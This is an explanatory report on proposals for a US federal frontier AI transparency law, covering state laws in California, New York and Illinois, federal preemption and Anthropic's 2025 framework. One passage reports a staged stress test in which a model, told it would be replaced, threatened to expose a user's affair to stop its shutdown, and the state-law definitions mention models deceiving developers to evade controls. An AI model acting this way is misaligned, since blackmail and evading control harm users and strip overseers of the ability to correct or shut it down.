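# Industry-Drafted Proposals for a Federal Frontier AI Transparency Law in the United States

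## Safety frameworks, state laws and how federal law displaces them

No U.S. federal statute requires AI companies to publish how they guard against catastrophes, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, which those laws cover, have drafted proposals for a federal law, as have investors and think tanks. Any such law has to settle what developers must disclose and what happens to the existing state laws, and a few words in a single clause can decide the second issue.

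### Frameworks and system cards

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A safety framework is a document the company publishes to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harm from, for example, AI help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. A typical framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the results that would count as a warning, and the safeguards that would then follow. A system card is published with a particular model and summarises the tests the model underwent, their results and the safeguards the company put in place. Outsiders can use system cards to check, to some extent, whether the company has kept the commitments in its framework.

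Companies published safety frameworks and system cards before any law required it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had a voluntary safety policy since 2023 and releases system cards with its new models, and it notes that other labs adopted similar practices. California's SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), finds that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Anthropic makes a similar argument for legislation, saying that a legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment, which a company can quietly drop once its models become more capable or competition increases. Such a law would add little burden for a company that already publishes, which is relevant when assessing a proposal drafted by one.

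SB 53 made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal duty, but it did not define a safe model. The framework must cover ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company picks the thresholds, but it can be fined for not complying with its own framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the power to check. A company could in principle comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

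### The three state laws

The final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws count a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model's contribution must take one of three forms: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

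The laws also share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. It covers tampering with model weights, theft of weights and loss of control of a model when any of these leads to death or injury, as well as any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

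| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | Safety framework, with a yearly review; transparency report with each new model (a system card will do) | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
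| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | No section on it | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
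| Status in December 2026 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties a year later |

The incident deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois it runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by leaving an internal investigation open. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must send that warning to the appropriate police or safety agency.

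A frontier developer's duties depend partly on its revenue. Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, which covers details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The main civil penalties in all three laws also apply only to these larger companies.

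The whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

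Illinois went furthest in checking compliance. It was the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor and the company may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit tests whether the company complies with the act's transparency section, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not directly assess whether the model is safe.

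California has since moved in the same direction, though through separate laws. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification.

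Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws differ. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, a common complaint among those who want a single federal rule. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), takes nearly the opposite view, that the three laws are substantially harmonised and already amount to a de facto national standard. The statutes support the second view on what companies must publish. They do differ on deadlines, audits and filings, and New York and Illinois also require companies to state who owns them and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. But a developer that follows the strictest rule on each point will mostly satisfy all three states.

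### When a state accepts a federal rule

Each law also includes a voluntary way to defer to a federal standard. *California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) explains that California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must aim at catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text, and following it counts as compliance with the state's reporting section. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates California law.

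In California, compliance with a federal law could replace only the state's incident reporting requirements. Developers would still have to publish a framework and a transparency report, whatever the federal law required. New York's provision is just as narrow and also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report. Illinois would accept compliance with a designated federal law in place of its whole act, but only if that law also requires outside audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's own. A federal incident reporting deadline of 15 days would match California's but would be hard to call equivalent to the 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

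### How preemption works

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, takes away the decision that deference leaves with the state. The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, and the closing section of SB 53 reflects this by providing that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Courts sometimes find preemption even where Congress wrote nothing about it, for instance when nobody could obey both laws at once. When Congress wants a clear result, it includes an express clause in the federal law describing which state laws lose their force.

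Much depends on the wording. Suppose, for example, that a state requires developers to report a serious incident to a state office within 3 days, and Congress then passes a law requiring a report to a federal office within 15 days.

If the federal law has no preemption clause, the developer must file both reports, one by day 3 and the other by day 15. Because the developer can obey both laws, a court would have little reason to set aside the state's deadline unless it found that the deadline interfered with one of Congress's goals.

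A federal minimum, or floor, overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force, just as states may set a minimum wage above the federal one. Our developer still reports to the state by day 3. The clause would change the deadline only in a state that allowed longer than the federal 15 days, such as 30, and the developer would then have 15.

A federal maximum, or ceiling, also displaces stricter state rules. If a state requires developers to report an incident within 3 days and federal law allows 15, the developer has until day 15, reports only to the federal office, and the state cannot fine it for missing the 3-day deadline. A clause can have this effect without using the word "maximum" or "ceiling". If it bars every state law on incident reporting by AI developers, it displaces the 3-day rule too, and the federal 15 days become the strictest deadline anyone can impose.

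A moratorium bans state AI laws for a fixed period, and Congress can pass one with or without a federal rule to replace them. Without a federal rule, the developer in the example would not have to report to anybody until the moratorium ends. The best-known attempt was a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1.

Savings clauses and sunset clauses can change this result. A savings clause lists the state laws that preemption leaves in force. If the list includes incident reporting, the state's 3-day deadline still applies even if the federal law sets a maximum. More often, the list protects laws of general application, such as those on fraud or negligence. The state could not then enforce a deadline written specifically for AI developers, but people harmed in the incident could still sue under the state's general laws. A sunset clause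 ends a provision on a set date. If only the preemption clause expires, the federal duty remains and the state can enforce its 3-day deadline again, unless it has repealed it. If the whole federal law expires, only the state's rule applies.

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of 2026, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, while sparing general laws and rules on what happens after a model's release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would be most affected, and warns that many state laws do not separate development from deployment so clearly. Incident reporting illustrates the difficulty. A model might escape its developer's control during training or while a customer is using it, and a state could argue that requiring reports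 of at least the second kind of incident falls outside the ban.

A federal minimum raises its own difficulty, because someone has to decide whether the state or federal rule is stricter. A 3-day deadline is obviously stricter than a 15-day one, but definitions can be harder to compare. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the same House draft defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do in one respect, because it does not require actual harm, and more narrowly in another, because it omits models that deceive their developers. A state with a shorter deadline and a narrower list of incidents would be stricter on one count and laxer on the other, and a court would have to decide how to weigh the two unless Congress specifies a method.

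### From a company's text to a law

A company cannot introduce a bill in Congress, but it can publish a white paper setting out what a law should achieve, or draft the statutory language itself. Neither has legal force. A white paper can call for a national standard without specifying whether that standard is a minimum or a maximum, whereas a draft statute needs wording that a court could apply.

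The text, or a bill based on its ideas, then needs a sponsor in the House or Senate to introduce it. Sponsors sometimes circulate a discussion draft first, to collect comments before they commit themselves. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act in this form. Once introduced, a bill gets a number and goes to a committee, whose members may hold hearings, rewrite it and vote on whether to send it on. Many bills get no further. The rest go to the floor, where the full chamber debates and votes on them. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president to sign or veto. A preemption clause can also be part of a larger bill on another subject, as the 2025 moratorium was.

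Members can change the bill's provisions on state law at any of these stages, so a company that supports one version may not support the next. A bill also lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, after which a sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill.

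## Attempts to block state AI laws without a federal standard

The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws gained momentum in early 2025, before any state had passed a frontier AI law. Its supporters offered little or nothing to replace the state laws they wanted to block, and the later proposals for a federal transparency law were largely a response to that gap.

### OpenAI's proposal of March 2025

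In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in a national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. The year before, California Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed strict security requirements and legal liability on frontier developers. In its response to the White House on 13 March, OpenAI (2025) asked for protection from state laws like SB 1047.

OpenAI proposed letting companies choose to work with a single office in the Commerce Department, perhaps a reorganised US AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed CAISI. The office would test models, coordinate technical standards for frontier models and share classified intelligence about threats such as espionage. In return, participating companies would get an easier route to government contracts and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model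 security. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal that companies that cooperated should not have to go through "the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than federal review.

Under OpenAI's preemption proposal, companies' commitments were voluntary, with no test that a model had to pass, no duty to publish anything and no penalty. Most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration similar access, as Meyer noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025), so the government would have given up state regulation for something it had largely secured before. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Congress would therefore have had to pass a law that bound the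 states while leaving companies' commitments voluntary.

In Nguyen's *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (2025), Dean Ball, who was then at the libertarian Mercatus Center and later drafted a federal statute of his own, said OpenAI's preemption request "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen explained that federal law often overrides state law, but OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state rules. The technical standards in OpenAI's plan only partly answer this objection, because they would have been voluntary.

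Other companies also wanted preemption. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, and called for a "unified national framework" focused on national security. It described the framework's aims but listed no duties for developers. Google also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta spent most of its submission defending open models, whose weights anyone can download, but also warned that differing state rules would raise costs and hold back innovation. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Uber and JPMorgan Chase asked for preemption outright, and lists no such request from Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic.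 Anthropic wanted the federal government to build up its capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks.

*a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed that the federal government lead on regulating the market for AI models while states police harmful conduct within their borders. It also argued that lawmakers should regulate harms rather than model development. Together, these principles would end states' authority over how companies build models, and the federal government would choose not to use its own.

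### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to the budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). This went much further than OpenAI's proposal, which sought relief only from rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that joined its scheme. The moratorium would also have covered existing and future state laws on AI in hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. It exempted criminal law, required nothing of companies in return, and did not replace the state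 rules with federal ones.

The moratorium's supporters favored the budget bill because Congress was passing it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another policy aim. The House drafters had linked the moratorium to $500 million for updating the Commerce Department's computer systems. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that nobody could seriously call a decade without state AI regulation a necessary condition of spending that money.

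The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, so that a state enforcing its AI laws could lose funding. This connected the provision more clearly to the budget but gave senators who valued the grants a new reason to oppose it.

*Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies treated the moratorium on state AI laws as a top priority, and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. Lawfare cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Google, IBM and a16z were also urging Washington to adopt national rules that would rein in the states. Anthropic opposed the moratorium.

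Republicans split over the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, while others objected to putting the broadband grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. Inside Privacy describes a compromise between her and Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn then abandoned it, and said in a statement to MeriTalk that the new language could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

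Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn offered the amendment with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and her fellow Republican Susan Collins. Cruz voted for it, although the moratorium was his own provision. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

The margin overstates how many senators rejected preemption itself, because once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had little to gain from voting for a measure that was going to lose. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, attributed the defeat to how the drafters had shaped the moratorium to satisfy the reconciliation rules, and expected Cruz to bring the moratorium back.

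### The defense bill and the December 2025 order

By August OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The final AI Action Plan endorsed a more limited form of preemption (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September Cruz released a legislative framework that again included a moratorium on state AI laws. He paired it with the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies request the suspension of federal rules that hindered them.

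In November, Republican leaders in the House looked to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" that month. But the defense bill is not a reconciliation bill, so it needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The Institute for Law & AI thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed and argued that Congress first had to settle which state laws to preempt and what kind of federal framework should replace them. Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

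The administration was meanwhile preparing to act alone. Reason (2025) reported that a draft executive order leaked in November and that Republican lawmakers said it violated the spirit of federalism. The White House held the order back for a few weeks, and Trump signed a revised version on 11 December 2025.

An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law. The National Law Review noted this shortly before the signing, quoting an OpenAI footnote about needing an act of Congress. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), therefore relied on lawsuits and money. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations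 or was otherwise unlawful.

Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their remaining broadband funding. The department had to look for laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Opponents of SB 53 could argue that its publication requirements fall into that category.

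One section instructed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start deciding whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the FCC's 90 days to start would begin only when Commerce published its list, and Commerce missed its deadline of 11 March 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department acted on time, setting up the task force on 9 January.

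Trump asked his advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress on preemption. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, a state's own purchase and use of AI, or data centers and computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The child safety exemption addressed one of Blackburn's complaints, but none of the listed exemptions covered catastrophic risk. The exemptions applied only to the recommendation, so the task force could in principle still sue over a child safety law.

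### The White House framework of March 2026

The advisers' recommendations appeared on 20 March 2026 as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, as well as their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and could not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Google had wanted similar protection for developers a year earlier.

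A ban on state regulation of AI development would probably have displaced most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both apply to companies because they train frontier models. The White House proposed some federal rules, but mainly on other subjects, such as requiring services likely to attract minors to have age checks and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. On frontier models, it asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies had the expertise to understand the models' capabilities, partly by consulting developers. It recommended no duty to publish safety frameworks or report incidents and opposed any new federal body to write AI rules, so the proposal offered little to replace the state rules on catastrophic risk.

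Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that technology companies praised the framework, but that a lack of consensus in Congress could doom it. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, called it "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". Just Security pointed out that "undue burden" has no established meaning in federal preemption law. If Congress copied the phrase into a statute, companies and states would have to go to court to learn which state laws were still valid.

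### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

Supporters of a single national rule point first to the cost of complying with many different state rules. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that companies could face 50 sets of safety standards, reporting requirements and reporting agencies. OpenAI counted 781 proposed state AI bills in March 2025, and Nguyen cited a slightly later count of 893. Ramaswamy and his colleagues at a16z said the burden would be greatest for startups, some of which have no lawyer on staff.

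Those totals are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. They count introduced bills, many of which never become law, on subjects as different as political deepfakes and utilities' use of AI. The three state frontier laws impose similar publication duties, and their revenue threshold exempts nearly all startups from the heavier duties. The complaint about cost is more convincing for laws on everyday uses of AI, because a small company might sell the same hiring tool in many states.

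In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that states cannot serve as laboratories for policy when one or two large ones effectively set the rules for everyone, and that California and New York should not dictate AI policy to the nation. This argument is in tension with the fear of 50 different regimes, because if every company follows California's rule, there is in practice one rule. But his objection to who writes that rule is fair, since voters in Ohio, for example, have no say over the California legislature.

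Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a related argument about interstate commerce. He told reporters that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce, MarketBeat reported. That is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it does not invalidate existing state laws. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farmers in other states. The Justice Department's task force would have to overcome that precedent if it challenged a state law only for its effects in other states.

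OpenAI put the most weight on competition with China. It argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that the cost of compliance could therefore reduce America's lead. The effect would depend on what a law requires. A rule that delayed a model's release might set a company back months, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents.

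State officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress, objecting that the bill contained no regulatory scheme to replace the state laws. A group of 260 state legislators sent their own letter opposing it in June. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that Republican governors also opposed it. Lawfare pointed out that in 2024 alone, 31 states enacted AI legislation or resolutions and at least 27 passed laws on deepfakes. It also warned that the moratorium would undo state privacy laws, although Congress had failed for years to pass a federal one.

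Their reply is strongest against a moratorium. It is weaker against a federal law that imposes comparable duties, because a federal protection would then replace the state one.

### Why preemption came to need a federal standard

On the night her deal with Cruz collapsed, Blackburn said that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law. She was willing to accept preemption only after Congress had legislated on the same subject.

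Other supporters of preemption also moved toward a federal standard because they needed Senate votes from outside the Republican Party. An attempt to pass preemption through reconciliation, which would have required only Republican votes, had failed. An ordinary bill would need 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats, so at least seven other senators would have to agree to displace state laws, several of which Democratic governors had signed. After the White House released its framework in March 2026, Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on a national law. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal legislation in June. The Great American AI Act draft, which had a Democrat as one of its two authors, paired preemption with federal duties for frontier developers.

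## Anthropic's transparency framework of July 2025

Anthropic began asking for a federal transparency law while the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On 5 June 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the moratorium in a *New York Times* article and asked the White House and Congress for a national transparency standard instead, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025).

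The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes the article at length. Amodei called the motives behind the moratorium understandable, citing worries about a patchwork of state laws and competition with China. But he thought that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze and that Congress had no federal plan to accompany it. The moratorium, he wrote, would leave Americans with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

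Under Amodei's proposed standard, developers would adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies along with their plans for reducing risks, and disclose what they had done after the tests to make a model safe. He illustrated the risks with one of Anthropic's stress tests, a staged scenario in which a user told the company's newest model that it would be replaced. The model had access to the user's emails and threatened to reveal the user's affair to his wife unless he called off the shutdown. Anthropic published that result voluntarily, and Amodei wanted the federal government to make such disclosures mandatory.

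Amodei also conditionally accepted preemption. He suggested that states could pass narrow transparency laws that a national transparency standard could later supersede.

Six days after the Senate removed the moratorium, Anthropic published its proposal in two parts. The announcement, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), explains six "core tenets" and the reasons for them. A two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, lists the duties in numbered clauses. Only the announcement gives dollar figures for deciding who would be covered, and only the outline describes penalties. Neither is a draft statute. The newsletter Last Week in AI Policy, in *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025), called the proposal "very light on detail" and interpreted this as a deliberate choice to keep the rules flexible.

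### Which companies it covers

The first tenet limits the law to the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic suggested identifying them by computing power, computing cost, performance in evaluations, annual revenue, and spending on research and development (R&D). Its only example figures were annual revenue of around $100 million, or R&D or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Anthropic said it had discussed these figures internally. It invited start-ups to comment on them and wanted lawmakers to review them periodically.

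The outline exempts start-ups and very small companies on the basis of "either" revenue or R&D spending, but does not make clear whether a company must comply if it exceeds one threshold or only if it exceeds both. The difference would matter for a lab that spends $2 billion a year on research but has nothing to sell yet, which would be covered under the first reading and exempt under the second. Under California's SB 53, the same lab would have only the basic duties, because the heavier ones depend on revenue.

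Evaluation performance is the most unusual of the five measures. A threshold based on computing power can miss a very capable model that a company trained with little computing power, a concern Anthropic raised about SB 53 two months later. A capability test would catch such a model, but someone would first have to choose the test and the passing score, and Anthropic did not specify who.

The proposal would have covered Anthropic under any of its example thresholds. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company's annualized revenue had reached $7 billion by October, up from $1 billion nine months earlier.

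### The safety framework and its publication

Under the second tenet, the announcement requires developers to have a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a secure development framework. The outline adds that they must "develop and follow" it before they release a model, so failing to follow it would itself be a breach.

The safety framework has to explain how the company assesses and reduces unreasonable catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and significant harm from models that act autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. Unlike the state laws' definitions, Anthropic's sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, but it is narrower on cyberattacks. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers because a criminal told it to, it is doing what its user intended, so the attack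 probably falls outside the definition.

The outline lists seven minimum standards. A safety framework must name the models it applies to, describe the company's tests and safeguards, and explain how the company can change the framework later. It must also name a corporate officer responsible for compliance, and describe how employees can raise concerns and what protects them from retaliation. The company must separately confirm, before releasing a model, that it has put the framework into practice, and must keep copies of every version for at least five years. Most of these standards are administrative. The one that deals directly with the risks requires the company to describe its tests and safeguards, but does not require any particular test or level of safety.

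Under the third tenet, the company publishes its safety framework on its website and certifies that it is complying. It can redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, as long as it briefly identifies and justifies each redaction. But the outline does not give any official the right to see the full text, so nobody outside the company could routinely check whether a redaction was justified.

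The fourth tenet requires a system card when the company releases a model, and another when it adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one.

A later dispute shows how much could depend on that phrase. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older model, whose existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think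 had already been running on the new model. Under Anthropic's proposal, Google would have decided first whether the new capability was substantial, and an attorney general who disagreed would have had to challenge that decision after the release.

### False statements and whistleblowers

The fifth tenet would make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it complies with its own safety framework. Anthropic presented this mainly as a way to protect whistleblowers. The connection between the two depends on how existing law works.

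California's general whistleblower statute bars employers from punishing workers who report a violation of any law to a government agency or within the company. It does not cover workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. When Anthropic made its proposal, companies' safety policies were voluntary, so an engineer who revealed that a company had skipped one of its own tests might have had no legal violation to report. If lying about compliance were illegal, the engineer could report the company for falsely claiming to have run the test.

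The ban would also help protect whistleblowers from trade secret claims. LawAI explains that since 2016 federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer with evidence of a false certification could therefore give either of them internal test records in confidence without breaking trade secret law in any state.

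Protection against dismissal would still vary from place to place, because no federal statute covers private-sector whistleblowers by default. Companies can also discourage disclosures with broad nondisclosure agreements, which the outline does not restrict. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, recommends that a separate federal bill on AI whistleblowers protect anyone who reports that a company has failed to follow its internal safety protocols. Under that rule, the engineer would not need to show that the company had lied.

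The outline bans "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance. It is unclear whether a misleading statement must also be intentional. The announcement suggests that it must, because Anthropic wanted enforcement to focus on "purposeful misconduct". The ban is narrower than the one in SB 53, which also covers statements about catastrophic risk itself. A company that followed its own framework but falsely described a model as harmless might not break Anthropic's rule.

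### Changing standards and enforcement

Under the sixth tenet, minimum standards would start out light and adapt as developers and governments learn which practices work. Anthropic did not explain how the standards would change. If Congress wrote them into a statute, it would have to amend the statute for each change or authorise an agency to update them, and the outline does not mention an agency.

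The outline's three lines on enforcement would authorise "the attorney general" to seek civil penalties for material violations and give companies 30 days to correct them. They do not specify the size of the penalties or define "material". The attorney general would presumably be the federal one under a federal law and a state one under a state law.

A right to cure usually means that a company can avoid a penalty by fixing the problem within a set period, in this case 30 days. This works well if a company forgets to post its system card, because it can still post it and the public gets the information a little late. It works less well for a false certification, because the company has already released the model by the time anyone objects. The outline does not exclude deliberate lies from the right to cure, and it does not specify when the 30 days begin.

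### A skipped test and a weak framework

Suppose a large lab promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The lab is behind schedule, so it releases a model without running the test and certifies that it followed its framework.

The lab has broken its duty to follow the framework, and if its managers knew about the missing test, the certification is also an intentionally false statement. If the system card omits the test, anyone can notice the gap by comparing the card with the framework, and including invented results would be a second false statement.

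The employees who would have run the test are the most likely to know. One of them could take the evidence to the attorney general, and in California the existing whistleblower statute would protect that employee from dismissal. Outside researchers might also find the gap by reading the published documents, unless the lab had redacted the relevant part. No auditor would visit the lab, and the outline does not provide for government inspections.

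The attorney general could then seek a civil penalty, but the lab would first have 30 days to fix the violation. If it ran the test and corrected its certification in that time, it might pay nothing. If the late test showed that the model was dangerous, the lab would have to apply the safeguards its framework prescribed for that result, but nobody could order it to withdraw the model.

Suppose another lab writes a much less demanding framework, in which it promises to ask its model 20 questions about biology and to add safeguards only if the model can design a new pathogen without human help. The lab asks the questions before every release, publishes the answers and truthfully certifies its compliance, but outside biologists consider the test useless.

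This lab has probably broken no rule, because it has described how it assesses and reduces the risk and has done what it described. An attorney general might argue that such a test fails to address "unreasonable" risk, but the outline requires a company only to explain its approach, not to have an adequate one. An employee who thought the test was reckless would have no violation to report, so California's general whistleblower statute would not help. The lab would face only the reaction of people who read its framework, such as customers, journalists and members of Congress. Anthropic was counting on that reaction, arguing that publication would let the public and policymakers tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones.

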